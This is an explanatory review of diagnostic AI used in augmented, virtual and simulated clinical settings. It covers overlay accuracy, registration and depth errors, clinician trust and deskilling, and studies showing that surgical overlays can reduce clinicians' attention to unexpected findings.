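# Clinicians and diagnostic AI in augmented and virtual settings: trust, skill and oversight

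## Diagnostic AI in augmented, virtual and simulated clinical settings

Diagnostic AI is software that learns from data to detect, label or classify disease or anatomy for a clinician. Most of it works on images, such as X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, microscope slides and video from a camera inside the body. Doctors first encountered it mostly as marks on stored scans, which they could read at a desk without hurry. Software now also adds its findings to the images clinicians work from during a procedure, for example as a box on live endoscopy video or a label on a navigation screen in the operating theatre. A few systems show images in a headset while the surgeon looks at the patient. In these settings, clinicians have to judge the software's findings while carrying on with the procedure, often with an instrument in hand.

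Whether diagnostic AI helps patients depends partly on how accurate the software is. It also depends on what the clinician notices, how much they trust the marks the software displays, and whether they could still do the job without them.

### What the software does and how often it is right

Detection software marks places that might be abnormal. Clinicians call it computer-aided detection (CADe) when it marks possible lesions without identifying them. Classification software names the finding, for instance by sorting a growth into harmless or precancerous. Segmentation software draws boundaries in a scan, such as around a tumour or each bone. Developers use these boundaries to build many of the 3D models that surgeons see in headsets. Some products label normal anatomy instead of disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) log of device notices, *CDRH New* (2026), lists a May 2026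 classification notice for devices that label structures on live ultrasound while an anaesthetist numbs part of the body.

A detector's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Suppose software checks 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a disease. If it flags 45 of those 50 and leaves 855 of the other 950 unflagged, its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Yet it has missed 5 sick patients and raised 95 false alarms, and fewer than a third of its 140 flags are right. A feature on radiologists in Knowable Magazine makes the more general point that most diseases are uncommon, so a test is used on far more healthy people than sick ones and has more chances to be wrong about them.

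Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gave the magazine a hypothetical case in which an AI tool finds 95% of the lung nodules on chest CT scans and radiologists find 90%. Langlotz argues that replacing the radiologists would still be a mistake, because people and software miss different nodules. At those rates, the tool misses 50 of every 1,000 nodules. A radiologist who looks only where the tool has put a mark would find none of those 50. One who reads the scans separately would find about 45, if the radiologist's misses are independent of the tool's. The real gain would probably be smaller, since faint nodules are hard for both to detect.

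### From the video monitor to the headset

Augmented reality (AR) adds computer-generated marks or images to the user's view of the real scene. Virtual reality (VR) replaces that view with a computer-generated scene. Extended reality (XR) covers both. An overlay is anything the computer adds to the real scene, such as a box, outline, label or 3D model. AR does not require a headset. FDA's *Augmented Reality and Virtual Reality in Medical Devices* defines AR to include real scenes viewed through a camera or on a display.

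That definition includes the live video monitor, the least immersive of these settings. In a colonoscopy, the doctor steers a camera through the bowel and watches the picture on a screen. CADe software analyses the same video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer. The FDA authorised one such system, Medtronic's GI Genius, in 2021, and endoscopy units use it in routine care. The benefit has solid support. An analysis of 43 clinical trials, cited by Knowable Magazine, found that colonoscopies with AI revealed more polyps than conventional ones.

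A colonoscopy monitor is therefore augmented, but it is not immersive in the strict sense. The screen stands to one side, and the doctor can see the room and look away by turning their head. Evidence from colonoscopy is still relevant to headsets because the mental task is similar. In both settings, a person searches a moving scene for something abnormal while software marks some parts of it but not others. If a box on a monitor draws the eye away from an unmarked lesion, there is little reason to expect a box in a headset to do so less. Findings about depth, field of view, discomfort, and whether an overlay sits on the right part of the body carry over poorly because they depend on the hardware.

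In *The Role of Mixed and Augmented Reality in Medical Visualization*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 313 studies of medical AR and found that monitors were the most common fixed display, because endoscopy, X-ray guidance and robotic surgery already use them. However, monitors add mental work because they show the picture away from the patient.

Before using a surgical navigation system, the team aligns the patient's scan with the body, a step called registration. The system then tracks the surgeon's instruments and shows their position on the scan. Surgeons routinely use these systems in sinus operations, where the eye and brain are millimetres away. FDA's list of authorised AR and VR devices includes two for ear, nose and throat surgery, Stryker's Scopis software (cleared in 2022) and Claronav's Navient (cleared in 2025). Both are listed for their augmented displays and do not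 necessarily use AI, since navigation can work without it.

An overlay can also appear inside a microscope, so the user doesn't have to look up from the eyepiece. Surgical microscopes already show guidance this way. Zou and colleagues note that these microscopes have sharp optics and a familiar viewpoint, but that their fixed mounting limits movement. The clearest diagnostic example is a prototype pathology microscope that Google researchers described in 2019. It projects outlines of suspected cancer onto the view of the slide.

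AR headsets either have clear lenses or show live video of the room on small screens in front of the eyes. If the overlay disappears, a surgeon looking through clear lenses can still see the patient, whereas a camera or software fault in a video headset can block the view of the patient too. The headset system with the longest record in surgery is probably xvision, a clear-lens system that shows navigation images to spine surgeons. FDA first cleared it in December 2019, and FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records the clearance of a further version on 31 July 2026. The trade publication ORTHOWORLD reported that xvision had been used on nearly 13,000 patients when its maker, Augmedics, agreed to sell exclusive rights to it in 2026, so it is in regular clinical use in at least some hospitals. However, that total counts AR operations and does not measure the use of AI in headsets.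 Augmedics launched its first AI application only in 2023, according to Becker's Spine Review's *Augmedics treats 5,000th patient using AR spine technology*.

Surgeons were using Apple's Vision Pro, a headset that films the room, in operations before FDA had authorised any app for use on it during surgery. According to Popular Science's *Surgeon wears Apple Vision Pro to fix cataract in medical first*, a surgeon in San Diego repaired a hernia with one in September 2024, and surgeons have since worn it in hundreds of operations. On 17 July 2026 FDA (2026) authorised SportSuite Vision, an app that shows the surgeon live camera video and scans during keyhole surgery on the hip. Stryker (2026), the company behind it, calls it the first app with FDA authorisation for use on the Vision Pro during an operation, and announced the first case, at Duke Health, on 1 September. FDA requires the labelling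 to tell users to keep an ordinary monitor available as a backup, and the rest of the team still watches ordinary monitors. The Israeli news site ynet's *קוקפיט כירורגי* ("surgical cockpit") explains that the app displays existing information in a new way and is not itself an AI system. It adds that neither FDA's public documents nor the company's announcement included comparative data showing better results for patients.

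VR hides the real patient, which makes it a poor fit for most procedures, but clinicians can use it beforehand to read or discuss scans. Almashmoum, Payton and colleagues, in *Understanding the Views of Health Care Professionals on the Usability and Utility*, describe a prototype from the University of Manchester. It is a virtual meeting room where up to ten people sit around a 3D scan, point at it with lasers, and ask a generative AI avatar for facts from the patient's history. Twelve people tried it for about 15 minutes each in early 2024 and gave it a mean usability score of 72.7 out of 100, which counts as good. Only one of the twelve was a radiologist and two were doctors. Some participants complained about the quality of the avatar's answers. The study did not test whether the room improved diagnosis, so it is evidence only that such a room can work.

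Simulation suites can be physical, with a manikin in a mock ward or operating theatre, or virtual. SimX, for example, is a VR system for practising clinical decisions on simulated patients. Scottish health boards named it among their products in the *UK XR Healthcare Market Assessment*, a survey based on freedom-of-information requests from 2025. Simulation is established in teaching, but simulated cases that include advice from a diagnostic AI are mainly used for research. They are valuable because the researcher can deliberately include wrong advice and observe how the clinician responds without putting a patient at risk.

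### How widely hospitals use these systems in 2026

Diagnostic AI is common, and most of it runs on ordinary screens. Knowable Magazine reports that FDA had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled devices by early 2026, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, counted 1,614 entries after FDA updated its list on 4 September. FDA's AR and VR list is much shorter. Exponent (2026), a consultancy, reports that it had 104 entries in December 2025, up from 39 three years earlier. Those entries include headset programs that treat pain and eye disorders and are not diagnostic. FDA warns that the AR and VR list is incomplete, and an authorised device may not be in use.

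Hospital surveys better reflect actual use. Of the 147 English NHS trusts that answered the UK survey, 53 reported having AR, VR or related technology. Thirty-four used it for staff training and 12, about one in twelve of all respondents, used it for clinical or surgical work. These figures combine AR and VR and do not show how many of the 12 use AI. Surgery is more prominent in the research literature, where two-thirds of the AR studies that Zou and colleagues reviewed concern use during operations.

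Specialists' descriptions fit the low numbers. In *Role of Augmented Reality in Tertiary Care*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 14 hospital consultants, Hobbs, Bull and colleagues note that day-to-day clinical practice involves very little AR. In *Extended Reality for Enhancing Surgery*, Zachmann, Haddawy and colleagues (2026) regard VR and AR as well proven for training and planning but describe their use during operations as "still in its infancy". On 30 November 2026, Ortho Spine News still treated one institution's first operation with a headset system as news, three years after the FDA first cleared that system (*First Augmented Reality Guided Spine Surgery with OnPoint AR Navigation*, 2026).

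People in the field disagree about what limits the use of headsets in clinics. Ferrer Costa, reporting on the UnitedXR Europe 2025 meeting, relays the view that the constraint is no longer technical capability but the difficulty of aligning industry, academic evidence and clinical governance. That may be true of VR for pain or teaching, but it looks too optimistic for surgery. Zachmann and colleagues still count the technology's limits among the barriers, along with regulation, and describe displays that don't clearly show how deep a structure lies. Research on diagnostic AI in headsets therefore has few working clinics to draw on, and much of the evidence below has to come from monitors, ordinary screens and simulations.

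### Trust, reliance, skill and oversight

Trust is a clinician's belief that the system will give good advice, and reliance is what the clinician does with that advice. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by counting how often clinicians' decisions follow the AI's advice. A tired radiologist may doubt a tool but accept its marks because checking them takes time. A colleague who trusts the same tool may still read every scan alone first. A study that measures only trust therefore does not show how clinicians would act on the system's advice.

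Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggested to Knowable Magazine that hospitals watch for both by tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the software. If a tool is right 95 times in 100 and a radiologist accepts 99 of its results, at least four of those acceptances are errors. But this method can miss both problems, because a radiologist who accepts 95 results may have rejected five correct ones and accepted all five mistakes. Calibrated trust has to match the tool's reliability on the case at hand, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to that. Kottler gives the example of a tool that errs on 30% of scans when the patient has moved in the scanner.

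Deskilling is the loss of an ability that a clinician once had. Never-skilling occurs when a trainee never acquires the ability because the AI did the task throughout training. Neither is visible in clinicians' results when they use the AI, which may remain excellent. Detecting deskilling requires testing clinicians without the AI, as researchers have begun to do in colonoscopy.

All of this matters for human oversight, the arrangements that let a competent person understand, question, override or stop an AI system in time to affect the outcome. Law or hospital policy can put a clinician in charge of the software, but the clinician can correct an error only after noticing it. To catch the 5 missed cases in the example of 1,000 patients, the clinician needs the attention to search images that the software left unmarked. Dismissing the 95 false alarms takes the skill to recognise healthy tissue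 even when a box around it suggests disease.

Older medical software is easier for doctors to check. For decades, electronic records have used fixed rules to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Langlotz says physicians override these warnings about half the time, since they can quickly weigh a stated rule against what they know of the patient. The neural networks behind most image analysis give a result without the reasoning that led to it, so the radiologist has to judge the image unaided, which is the ability that deskilling would weaken. Training in the software's typical failures would help, but in a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, more than a quarter of the physicians who responded had received no training about AI, and 11% had received a lot.

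## How an AI finding is placed in the clinician's view, and how the display can mislead

To check an AI finding, a clinician has to know which tissue it refers to. On a stored scan this is rarely in doubt, because the software marks the same image it analysed. A headset has to map the finding from a scan onto the patient, and the mark can shift at several steps in that process, so a correct finding can appear over the wrong tissue.

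### From the camera to the overlay

Placing an AI finding in the clinician's view takes up to five steps: capturing an image, running the AI on it, registering the result to the patient, tracking everything that moves, and drawing the overlay. A colonoscopy monitor needs no registration or tracking, because the box is drawn on the same video the AI analysed. A headset that shows a tumour beneath the skin needs all five steps, and the first two may happen days before the operation.

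Capture turns light, X-rays or sound into an image or a set of measured points on a surface. Software cannot find a lesion that was hidden behind a fold or lost in glare. Headsets measure the distance to a surface with depth sensors, which are particularly error-prone on skin. *AR Surgical Navigation With Surface Tracing* (Fischer, Potts and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test in which the sensor in Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset was off by an average of 7.6 mm on human skin before correction. An accurate scan can also go out of date during surgery, for example when the brain shifts. Zou and colleagues describe systems that update the overlay with a new MRI scan partway through the operation, but cost and time keep this uncommon.

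The AI takes the image and returns a label, a box or an outline. It can miss disease, flag healthy tissue or draw an edge in the wrong place. If segmentation software draws one side of a tumour 3 mm too far in, the headset will show the same error even if every later step is perfect.

Registration finds the rotation R and shift t that best align the model built from the scan with a set of points measured on the patient. In one common method, the surgeon touches landmarks such as the corners of the eyes with a tracked pointer. Software chooses R and t to minimise the sum of the squared distances |Rm + t − p|², where m is a landmark on the model and p is the same landmark on the patient. Fischer and colleagues use six landmarks around the eyes and ears, then have the surgeon trace the surface with the pointer to refine the fit. The whole procedure takes under two minutes. But a small rotation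 error that barely shows at the landmarks can cause a larger misalignment at a target deep in the head.

A single rotation and shift can align an overlay with a skull, but not with a liver, which changes shape during surgery and moves as the patient breathes. *Mixed Reality Guidance of a Surgical Scalpel Using Magic Leap* (2025), a study on a 3D-printed liver, lists this among the obstacles to using such overlays in real operations.

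The system tracks the headset, the patient and the instruments, often with cameras that detect markers attached to them, such as printed patterns or reflective balls. It also needs the position of each instrument's tip relative to its marker. To measure this, the user can pivot the tool about its tip while the software calculates which point stayed still. In *SurgNavAR*, Thabit, Benmahdjoub and colleagues (2026) tested a complete system of this kind with two headsets on phantoms (models of body parts). The tip position was accurate to about 1 mm and the registration to about 3 mm, and the average error in reaching a target was under 5 mm. When a marker leaves the camera's view, the system can keep using its last known position. If the patient then moves, the overlay stays where it was and no longer lines up with the patient's body.

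The renderer uses all these positions to draw the overlay, with a slightly different image for each eye. The overlay can appear late, at the wrong depth, or over something the surgeon needs to see.

### A wrong finding or a misplaced mark

Suppose a headset outlines tissue that looks healthy. The AI may have raised a false alarm, in which case the surgeon should ignore the outline. Or the AI may have found a real tumour, and a registration error may have moved the outline 8 mm away from it. The surgeon should then search nearby, because dismissing the outline would leave the tumour behind. The outline looks the same in both cases. Accuracy figures for the AI are little help if they come from tests on stored images, which don't involve registration. The distinction between AI errors and registration errors also matters when reading injury reports about TruDi, a sinus navigation system to which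 its maker added AI.

An AI mistake can also cause a misplaced mark. In *Marker-free deformable registration and fusion for augmented reality-guided positive margin localization* (Yang, Benson and colleagues, 2026), an AI model outlines a surgical wound in a depth-camera image, and later steps use the edge of that outline for alignment. A person corrects the outline by hand. Without that correction, an error in recognising the wound would cause an error in position.

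People are poor at spotting a bad registration, at least on X-rays. *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality* (Cho, Do and colleagues, 2025) asked five people with engineering backgrounds to judge whether a CT scan of a pelvis had been aligned with an X-ray to within an average error of 2 mm. After weighting for how often each kind of case occurred, they were right 54.7% of the time unaided and about 71% of the time with advice from an AI trained to check alignments, but they often failed to overrule the AI when it was wrong. About 72% of the alignments in the test set were bad, so rejecting every one would have been slightly more accurate than judging them with the AI's help. The sample was small and surgeons might do better, but the result is a reason not to rely on a visual check alone.

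### How far a small error moves a mark

When the system misjudges direction, the sideways shift of a mark grows with distance. If the estimate is off by an angle θ, a mark at distance d shifts by d × tan θ. At 500 mm, roughly arm's length, an error of 1 degree shifts the mark by about 8.7 mm.

A delay in the overlay causes an error only while something is moving. If tissue moves at 50 mm per second and the overlay is 100 milliseconds late, the mark trails the tissue by 5 mm. Delay therefore matters less for bone that the team can hold still than for bowel or a breathing patient's liver.

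Spinal surgery allows less error than either example. Cho and colleagues cite a required accuracy of between 0.0 mm, which allows no error, and 3.8 mm, from a 2001 study of pedicle screws, which surgeons drive into the vertebrae close to the spinal cord. Even with the 3.8 mm limit, the angular error at a distance of 500 mm would have to stay below about 0.4 degrees. With movement of 50 mm per second, the delay would have to stay below 76 milliseconds.

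### Measured accuracy in two studies

Fischer and colleagues tested how well a HoloLens 2 headset could guide a catheter into the fluid-filled cavities of the brain, a procedure that relieves pressure inside the skull. Surgeons usually do this by hand, using landmarks on the head, and miss the cavity in 10% to 40% of cases. Seven neurosurgeons or trainees and two engineers each placed 12 thin metal rods in 3D-printed heads filled with gel. For six of the rods, the headset showed only a fixed image of the planned path over the head. For the other six, it also tracked the tool and showed an arrow for direction and a number for the remaining depth. CT scans then showed where the rods ended up.

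The median distance from the tip to the target was 17.5 mm with the fixed picture and 4.3 mm with tool tracking. Most of the gain was in depth, where the median error fell from 14.5 mm to 2.2 mm. Sideways error fell from 6.9 mm to 2.5 mm, partly because users held a straighter course. Their median angular error was 4.3 degrees with the fixed picture and 2.3 degrees with tracking. Over the 7 cm or so that a catheter travels, those angles produce sideways errors of about 5 mm and 3 mm (distance × tan(angle)).

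Both conditions used the same registration, so poor alignment does not explain why the fixed picture did so much worse. A more likely reason is that users could not see how deep the tool was. They rated the ease of judging depth at an average of 1.8 out of 5 with the fixed picture and 4.7 with tool tracking. Tracking seemed to slow them down. The median insertion took 48 seconds with tracking and 25.5 with the fixed picture, though with only nine users that difference could be due to chance.

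The study did not include a freehand group, so it can't show that the headset beats ordinary practice. It also used gel, which does not shift as a brain does. Four of the researchers belong to the founding team of Xironetic, a company with an interest in the result. The AI did not have to diagnose anything, so the experiment is evidence about displays rather than diagnostic AI.

In the tumour-margin study by Yang, Benson and colleagues, a pathologist supplies the finding. When surgeons remove a tumour from the head or neck, a pathologist checks whether cancer reaches the cut edge, or margin. If it does, the surgeon has to find the matching spot in the wound and remove more tissue, often guided only by a phrase such as "anterior-inferior region". In one earlier study the researchers cite, only 29% of these second removals contained more cancer or severe precancerous change. The study's system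 scans the removed tissue in 3D so that the pathologist can mark the spot on the model. The HoloLens 2 headset then shows that spot as a green sphere in the wound.

Five surgeons and trainees used the headset to look for hidden targets in two wounds on cadaver tissue, one on the cheek and one on the scalp. Their average error was 21.4 mm with a verbal description, 16.1 mm when they could also examine the removed tissue, and 6.2 mm with the headset. Even the smaller error matters, because a few millimetres can separate a tumour from a nerve in this region.

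The researchers also measured the error at each step. Removed tissue shrinks and bends, and modelling this was the largest source of error, at 7.6 mm for the cheek and 3.7 mm for the scalp. Aligning the result with the headset's view had an average error of about 2.2 mm, which increased when surgical drapes hid most of the head. The final error is not the sum of these, because surgeons place the tool on tissue they can see and so correct part of the error. The software does not show the overlay if it finds no plausible fit, and adds a warning if the fit is doubtful.

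In interviews afterwards, participants said the overlay was 1 to 2 mm off sideways for targets at the wound's edge, but up to 1 cm off in depth for deep targets. These figures are only impressions, but they fit the pattern in the catheter study, where depth was also the bigger problem.

### Why depth is hard to judge

People judge nearby distances partly from how far their eyes turn inwards and partly from how their eyes focus, and the two normally agree. A headset shows each eye a slightly different picture, so the eyes turn inwards as if the overlay were inside the patient, but they must focus at the one distance the display sets. Researchers call this mismatch the vergence-accommodation conflict. Both *Varifocal Displays Reduce the Impact of the Vergence-Accommodation Conflict* (2026) and *Evaluating the Vergence-Accommodation Conflict in Gaze-Based 3D Target Selection* (2026) link it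 to errors in judging depth, and the second also links it to visual discomfort.

Small angular errors in the display also shift an overlay's apparent depth more than its sideways position. If a person's eyes are 63 mm apart, their lines of sight meet at about 7 degrees on an object 500 mm away. If the display gets that angle wrong by 0.1 degrees, the overlay appears about 7 mm too near or too far. A sideways error of 0.1 degrees moves it by only 0.9 mm.

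Overlap is another depth cue, because a near object hides a far one. Clear-lens headsets add light to the view but cannot fully block what lies behind the overlay, so it looks partly transparent. Unless the system tracks the surgeon's instrument, the overlay also covers the instrument even when the instrument is closer. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested both effects in *Impact of Target and Tool Visualization on Depth Perception and Usability*, with ten people wearing HoloLens 2. When participants reached for a virtual ball, they went a median of 32 mm too far if it was transparent and 21 mm too far if it looked more solid.

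Participants then used a real probe to touch a dot on a virtual skull. With a solid-looking skull, the median error was 12 mm when the image covered the probe and 5 mm when the software tracked the probe and cut away the part of the image behind it. Participants compared the covered version to reaching for something behind a curtain. Making the skull transparent helped a little when the probe was untracked, but slightly increased the error when it was tracked. Designers therefore need to know whether the system tracks the instrument before they choose a level of transparency.

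Headsets do much better when depth hardly matters. In *Head-Mounted Display-Based Augmented Reality for Image-Guided Media Delivery to the Heart*, people doing a simplified flat task had an error of 1.1 mm with HoloLens 2, compared with 4.03 mm with a monitor. In *HoloInjection*, a study of needle guidance for spinal injections, participants judged whether a needle tilted left or right more accurately than whether it tilted towards or away from them. The display in the catheter study gives the remaining depth as a number, so the surgeon does not have to judge it by eye.

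### When the overlay covers something important

An accurately placed overlay can still hide tissue or an instrument. This problem is separate from inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice things in plain sight. The simplest remedy is to draw less. *StraightTrack* (2024), a system for inserting wires through the skin, marks the entry and exit points with dotted circles and lines to keep the surgeon's view clear. *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery*, a review of surgical headsets, suggests showing guidance next to the operating site. This would leave the site uncovered and make precise registration less important, but the surgeon would again have to mentally map the guidance onto the patient.

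Software can also check whether an overlay is hiding a surgical instrument. *Real-Time Visual Obstruction Detection in Surgical Augmented Reality* (Yang, Xiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the area the overlay covers by comparing the camera image with and without it. A vision-language model, an AI that can describe images in words, names the instrument in the plain image, and another model outlines it. The system then checks whether the outline and the covered area overlap. To save time, a small model handles the easy images and passes doubtful ones to a larger model.

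The researchers tested this on 350 photographs, each showing one surgical instrument with an overlay added. The system judged obstruction correctly in 87.4% of them, making 44 errors, and took an average of 479 milliseconds. In one failure, it mistook a scalpel for a thermometer and raised a false alarm. In another, it recognised a syringe but could not outline it, and so missed the obstruction.

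The system named the instrument correctly in only 75% of the photographs, so in at least 12% it was right about the obstruction without having identified the tool. That is a weak basis for a safety check. The 479-millisecond delay would also matter, because an instrument moving at 50 mm per second travels about 24 mm in that time. The test also used still photographs and covered only hidden instruments. Hidden anatomy may be harder to detect, because blood vessels and nerves vary between patients and often have no clear edge.

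### The augmented reality microscope

The augmented reality microscope avoids most of these alignment problems. *Microscope 2.0* (Chen, Gadepalli and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's prototype, in which a camera photographs the slide through the same optics that serve the eyepiece. The AI analyses the picture, and a small display sends the result back into the light path, usually as an outline so that it does not obscure the cells. Because the camera and the pathologist share one view, the system does not need to register a patient or track the viewer's head. The specimen is also a thin, flat slice, so there is almost no depth to misjudge. The team did have to position the display within 1 mm of the plane where the specimen appears, so that outlines would stay in place when the viewer's eye moved.

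Delay was harder to fix, because pathologists move slides quickly. The first version took 2,126 milliseconds to show a result. The engineers cut this to 296 milliseconds by running several stages at once and removing repeated calculations. The team judged this fast enough for routine work, since pathologists usually look at each spot for 200 to 400 milliseconds. An outline can still lag while the slide is moving.

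Once the slide is still, an outline around healthy tissue almost certainly means the AI is wrong. Chen and colleagues tested the AI on 1,000 views from 50 lymph-node slides and 1,360 views from 34 prostate slides. Given a random view with cancer and a random view without, the AI would score the cancerous one higher 95 to 98% of the time, depending on the tissue and magnification. The test measured the AI's accuracy through the microscope's camera, not whether pathologists made better diagnoses with it.

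Later work has begun to study the people using these microscopes. *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology*, a review, describes a preliminary study in which an AI microscope helped specialists detect more abnormal cervical samples. Their consistency when reading the same samples twice rose from 0.649 to 0.706, where 1 is perfect agreement. Other teams are adapting the design to new tasks. *Augmented reality microscopy to bridge trust* (2025) describes a microscope with several viewing heads and an AI that scores PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose cancer drugs. Mohamed, Yuriko and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Augmented Reality Microscope for Real-Time Sperm Detection and Tracking in Micro-TESE*, use AI to mark sperm in testicular tissue during infertility treatment, a search that can take an embryologist 1.8 to 7.5 hours by eye.

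## What an overlay does to attention

Even an overlay that is correctly placed and hides nothing can change what the clinician notices. People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, so they search an image by moving their eyes. Bright edges, movement and sudden changes attract the eyes, as does anything that resembles the target. For example, a radiologist looking for pale, round nodules will tend to look at pale, round shapes.

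A box around a suspected lesion draws a clinician's attention because it appears suddenly in a strong colour and because the clinician knows it may well contain what they are looking for. If the box is right, they can skip much of the search and start judging the tissue. But while they examine the box, they have less attention for the rest of the image.

Psychologists use two terms for this problem. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible because attention is on another task. Attentional tunnelling is focusing on one display or task for longer than is safe, given what else needs watching. A surgeon can tunnel on a navigation display without missing anything if nothing else goes wrong in the meantime.

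People can look at a polyp and still miss it. *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps*, an eye-tracking study of 11 trainees and medical students, divides missed polyps into gaze errors, where the person never looked at the polyp, and cognitive errors, where they looked at it but did not mark it. An overlay could contribute to either kind of error, but a reminder to look around the whole screen would help only with gaze errors.

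Pilots had this problem before surgeons did, with head-up displays that show flight information over the view ahead. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025), in *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs*, describe an early NASA test in which two of eight pilots never saw an aircraft taxiing onto their runway. In a later simulator experiment, pilots saw identical symbols either over the outside view or lower down on the instrument panel, and they responded more slowly to an unexpected aircraft when the symbols were over the view.

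### What experts miss without an overlay

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules on chest CT scans. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not see it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

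*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the gorilla test with real disease, which radiologists do need to find. Fifty radiologists, half of them still in training, marked lung nodules on a series of CT scans. The last scan also showed a 9.1 cm breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists missed the mass and 15 missed the nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where a person searching for lung nodules has little reason to look.

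The radiologists who missed the mass were about as experienced as those who reported it, having worked for an average of 12.1 and 12.8 years since medical school, and both groups found just under 60% of the nodules. Another 30 radiologists viewed the same scan with a list of possible findings to tick, which included a breast mass and swollen nodes. Only one missed the mass and three missed the nodes. Because the list hinted at the answer, this result shows that the mass was easy to see but is weaker evidence of how often radiologists would report it in ordinary work. The experiment also used only one scan, and the participants knew that no patient depended on them.

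Neither experiment involved AI or an overlay. Skilled people miss large, visible abnormalities when they are absorbed in a narrow task, so a surgeon who misses something while using AR might have missed it anyway. To measure the overlay's effect, a study needs a control group that does the same task without the overlay.

### Surgical overlays against a plain view

*Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (Dixon, Daly and colleagues, 2013) included such a group. The researchers asked 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope to a target point in a cadaver. They randomly assigned 17 to the ordinary video and 15 to the same video with the outlines of hidden structures, such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves, drawn over it. They had also arranged two surprises close to the target, a screw and a serious complication in which an optic nerve was draped into the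 sinus.

The overlay made people more accurate, with a median distance from the target of 2.1 mm, compared with 4.1 mm for the control group. It also made them far less likely to notice unexpected findings. Seven of the 17 controls noticed the complication and seven noticed the screw. In the AR group, nobody noticed the complication and one person noticed the screw. These counts are generous, because only four participants mentioned anything unusual before the researchers asked about specific findings.

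Five of the 17 controls (29%) noticed neither surprise, compared with 14 of the 15 people with the overlay (93%). The difference, about 64 percentage points, is the overlay's own effect. With groups this small, the true difference could be a good deal smaller or larger, but chance is very unlikely to explain all of it.

That comparison doesn't show whether the problem came from drawing on the video or from giving people extra guidance to follow. In 2014, Dixon's group tested this by giving 50 participants the same navigation information, either over the endoscope video or on a second monitor. Eight of the 25 people with the overlay noticed the screw, compared with 15 of the 25 with the second monitor, a difference that could be due to chance. Almost nobody in either group noticed the complication. The overlay group was no more accurate this time, presumably because everyone had the same guidance.

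A 2015 experiment points more strongly to the guidance itself. Fifty medical students and junior doctors, none with endoscopic experience, searched a model head for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Nine of the ten who worked without guidance noticed a surgical clip that the researchers had left in the model. Only four of ten noticed it when they had brain scans on a separate screen, the conventional arrangement. Four of ten also noticed it with a wire-mesh overlay, as did four of ten with a partly transparent overlay that they could switch on as needed, and two of ten with a solid overlay. All the forms of guidance improved speed and precision. The groups are too small to rank the displays, but people with guidance on a separate screen clearly still noticed the clip less often than those with no guidance.

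A randomised trial using a video of a robotic partial nephrectomy, the removal of part of a kidney, found no loss of attention from the overlay. The 73 participants, surgeons and trainees with an average of eight years' experience since qualifying, watched the operation with no overlay, a wireframe overlay or a solid one. Some had to count the instruments' movements, while the others only watched. A swab was visible at the edge of the scene and a suture in the centre.

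Seven of 24 people noticed the swab without an overlay, seven of 24 with the wireframe and five of 25 with the solid version. Twenty-two people in each group noticed the suture. Counting made a much larger difference than the overlay. Only 8% of those who counted noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who just watched. About nine in ten noticed the suture either way, so counting mainly made people miss what lay at the edge of the scene.

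These results can be reconciled because the tasks differed. Dixon's participants had to steer using the overlay and keep a tracked probe in view of the navigation cameras, whereas the people watching the kidney operation did not need the overlay for anything. An overlay may therefore do little harm until someone has to work with it, which is its purpose in surgery. The kidney trial is also weak evidence about the swab, because so few people noticed it without an overlay that the number had little room to fall. It is stronger evidence about the suture, where a loss as large as the one Dixon and colleagues found would have been obvious.

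### How far this supports claims about clinical error

A 2024 review of inattentional blindness in medicine found only 14 experimental papers, including all those above. Under its strict definition, the object must be entirely unexpected, the main task must not require finding it, and researchers must check directly whether people noticed it. By that standard, most of the 14 are doubtful examples of inattentional blindness. Dixon's experiments and the nephrectomy trial each planted two objects, and a person who spots one may start looking for others. The breast mass in the study by Williams and colleagues is something radiologists are supposed to report, so some of them may have been partly on the lookout for such findings. The misses could then reflect attention divided between two tasks. Almost all of the papers also did not fully explain what counted as noticing.

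The distinction hardly matters to a patient, who is in danger either way if the surgeon misses an optic nerve in the instrument's path. It matters more for prevention, because training and careful staff selection can improve divided attention but may do little to help people notice objects they don't expect.

A bigger obstacle is that the experiments used simulations, videos, stored scans and cadavers. In a real operation, a colleague may notice the screw, and the surgeon may pass the same spot several times. But real complications are rarer than planted ones, and people are worse at finding rare things. The error rate in practice could therefore be lower or higher than in the laboratory. Case reports show that serious misses happen in hospitals. In one, staff left a 15 cm piece of catheter in a patient, and it went unnoticed for 12 years despite X-rays and CT scans that could have revealed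 it. But a case report cannot establish where anyone's attention was, and this one did not involve an overlay. The experiments support the claim that a surgeon concentrating on guidance can miss a serious and visible problem, but they cannot be used to estimate how many patients AR has harmed this way.

### Where clinicians look when AI draws the box

The overlays in the surgical experiments showed anatomy or guidance, not AI predictions. Evidence about AI marks comes mostly from eye tracking on ordinary screens. In a 2015 study of bowel CT scans, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015), computer marks drew radiologists' eyes to polyps sooner but made the scans take longer to read.

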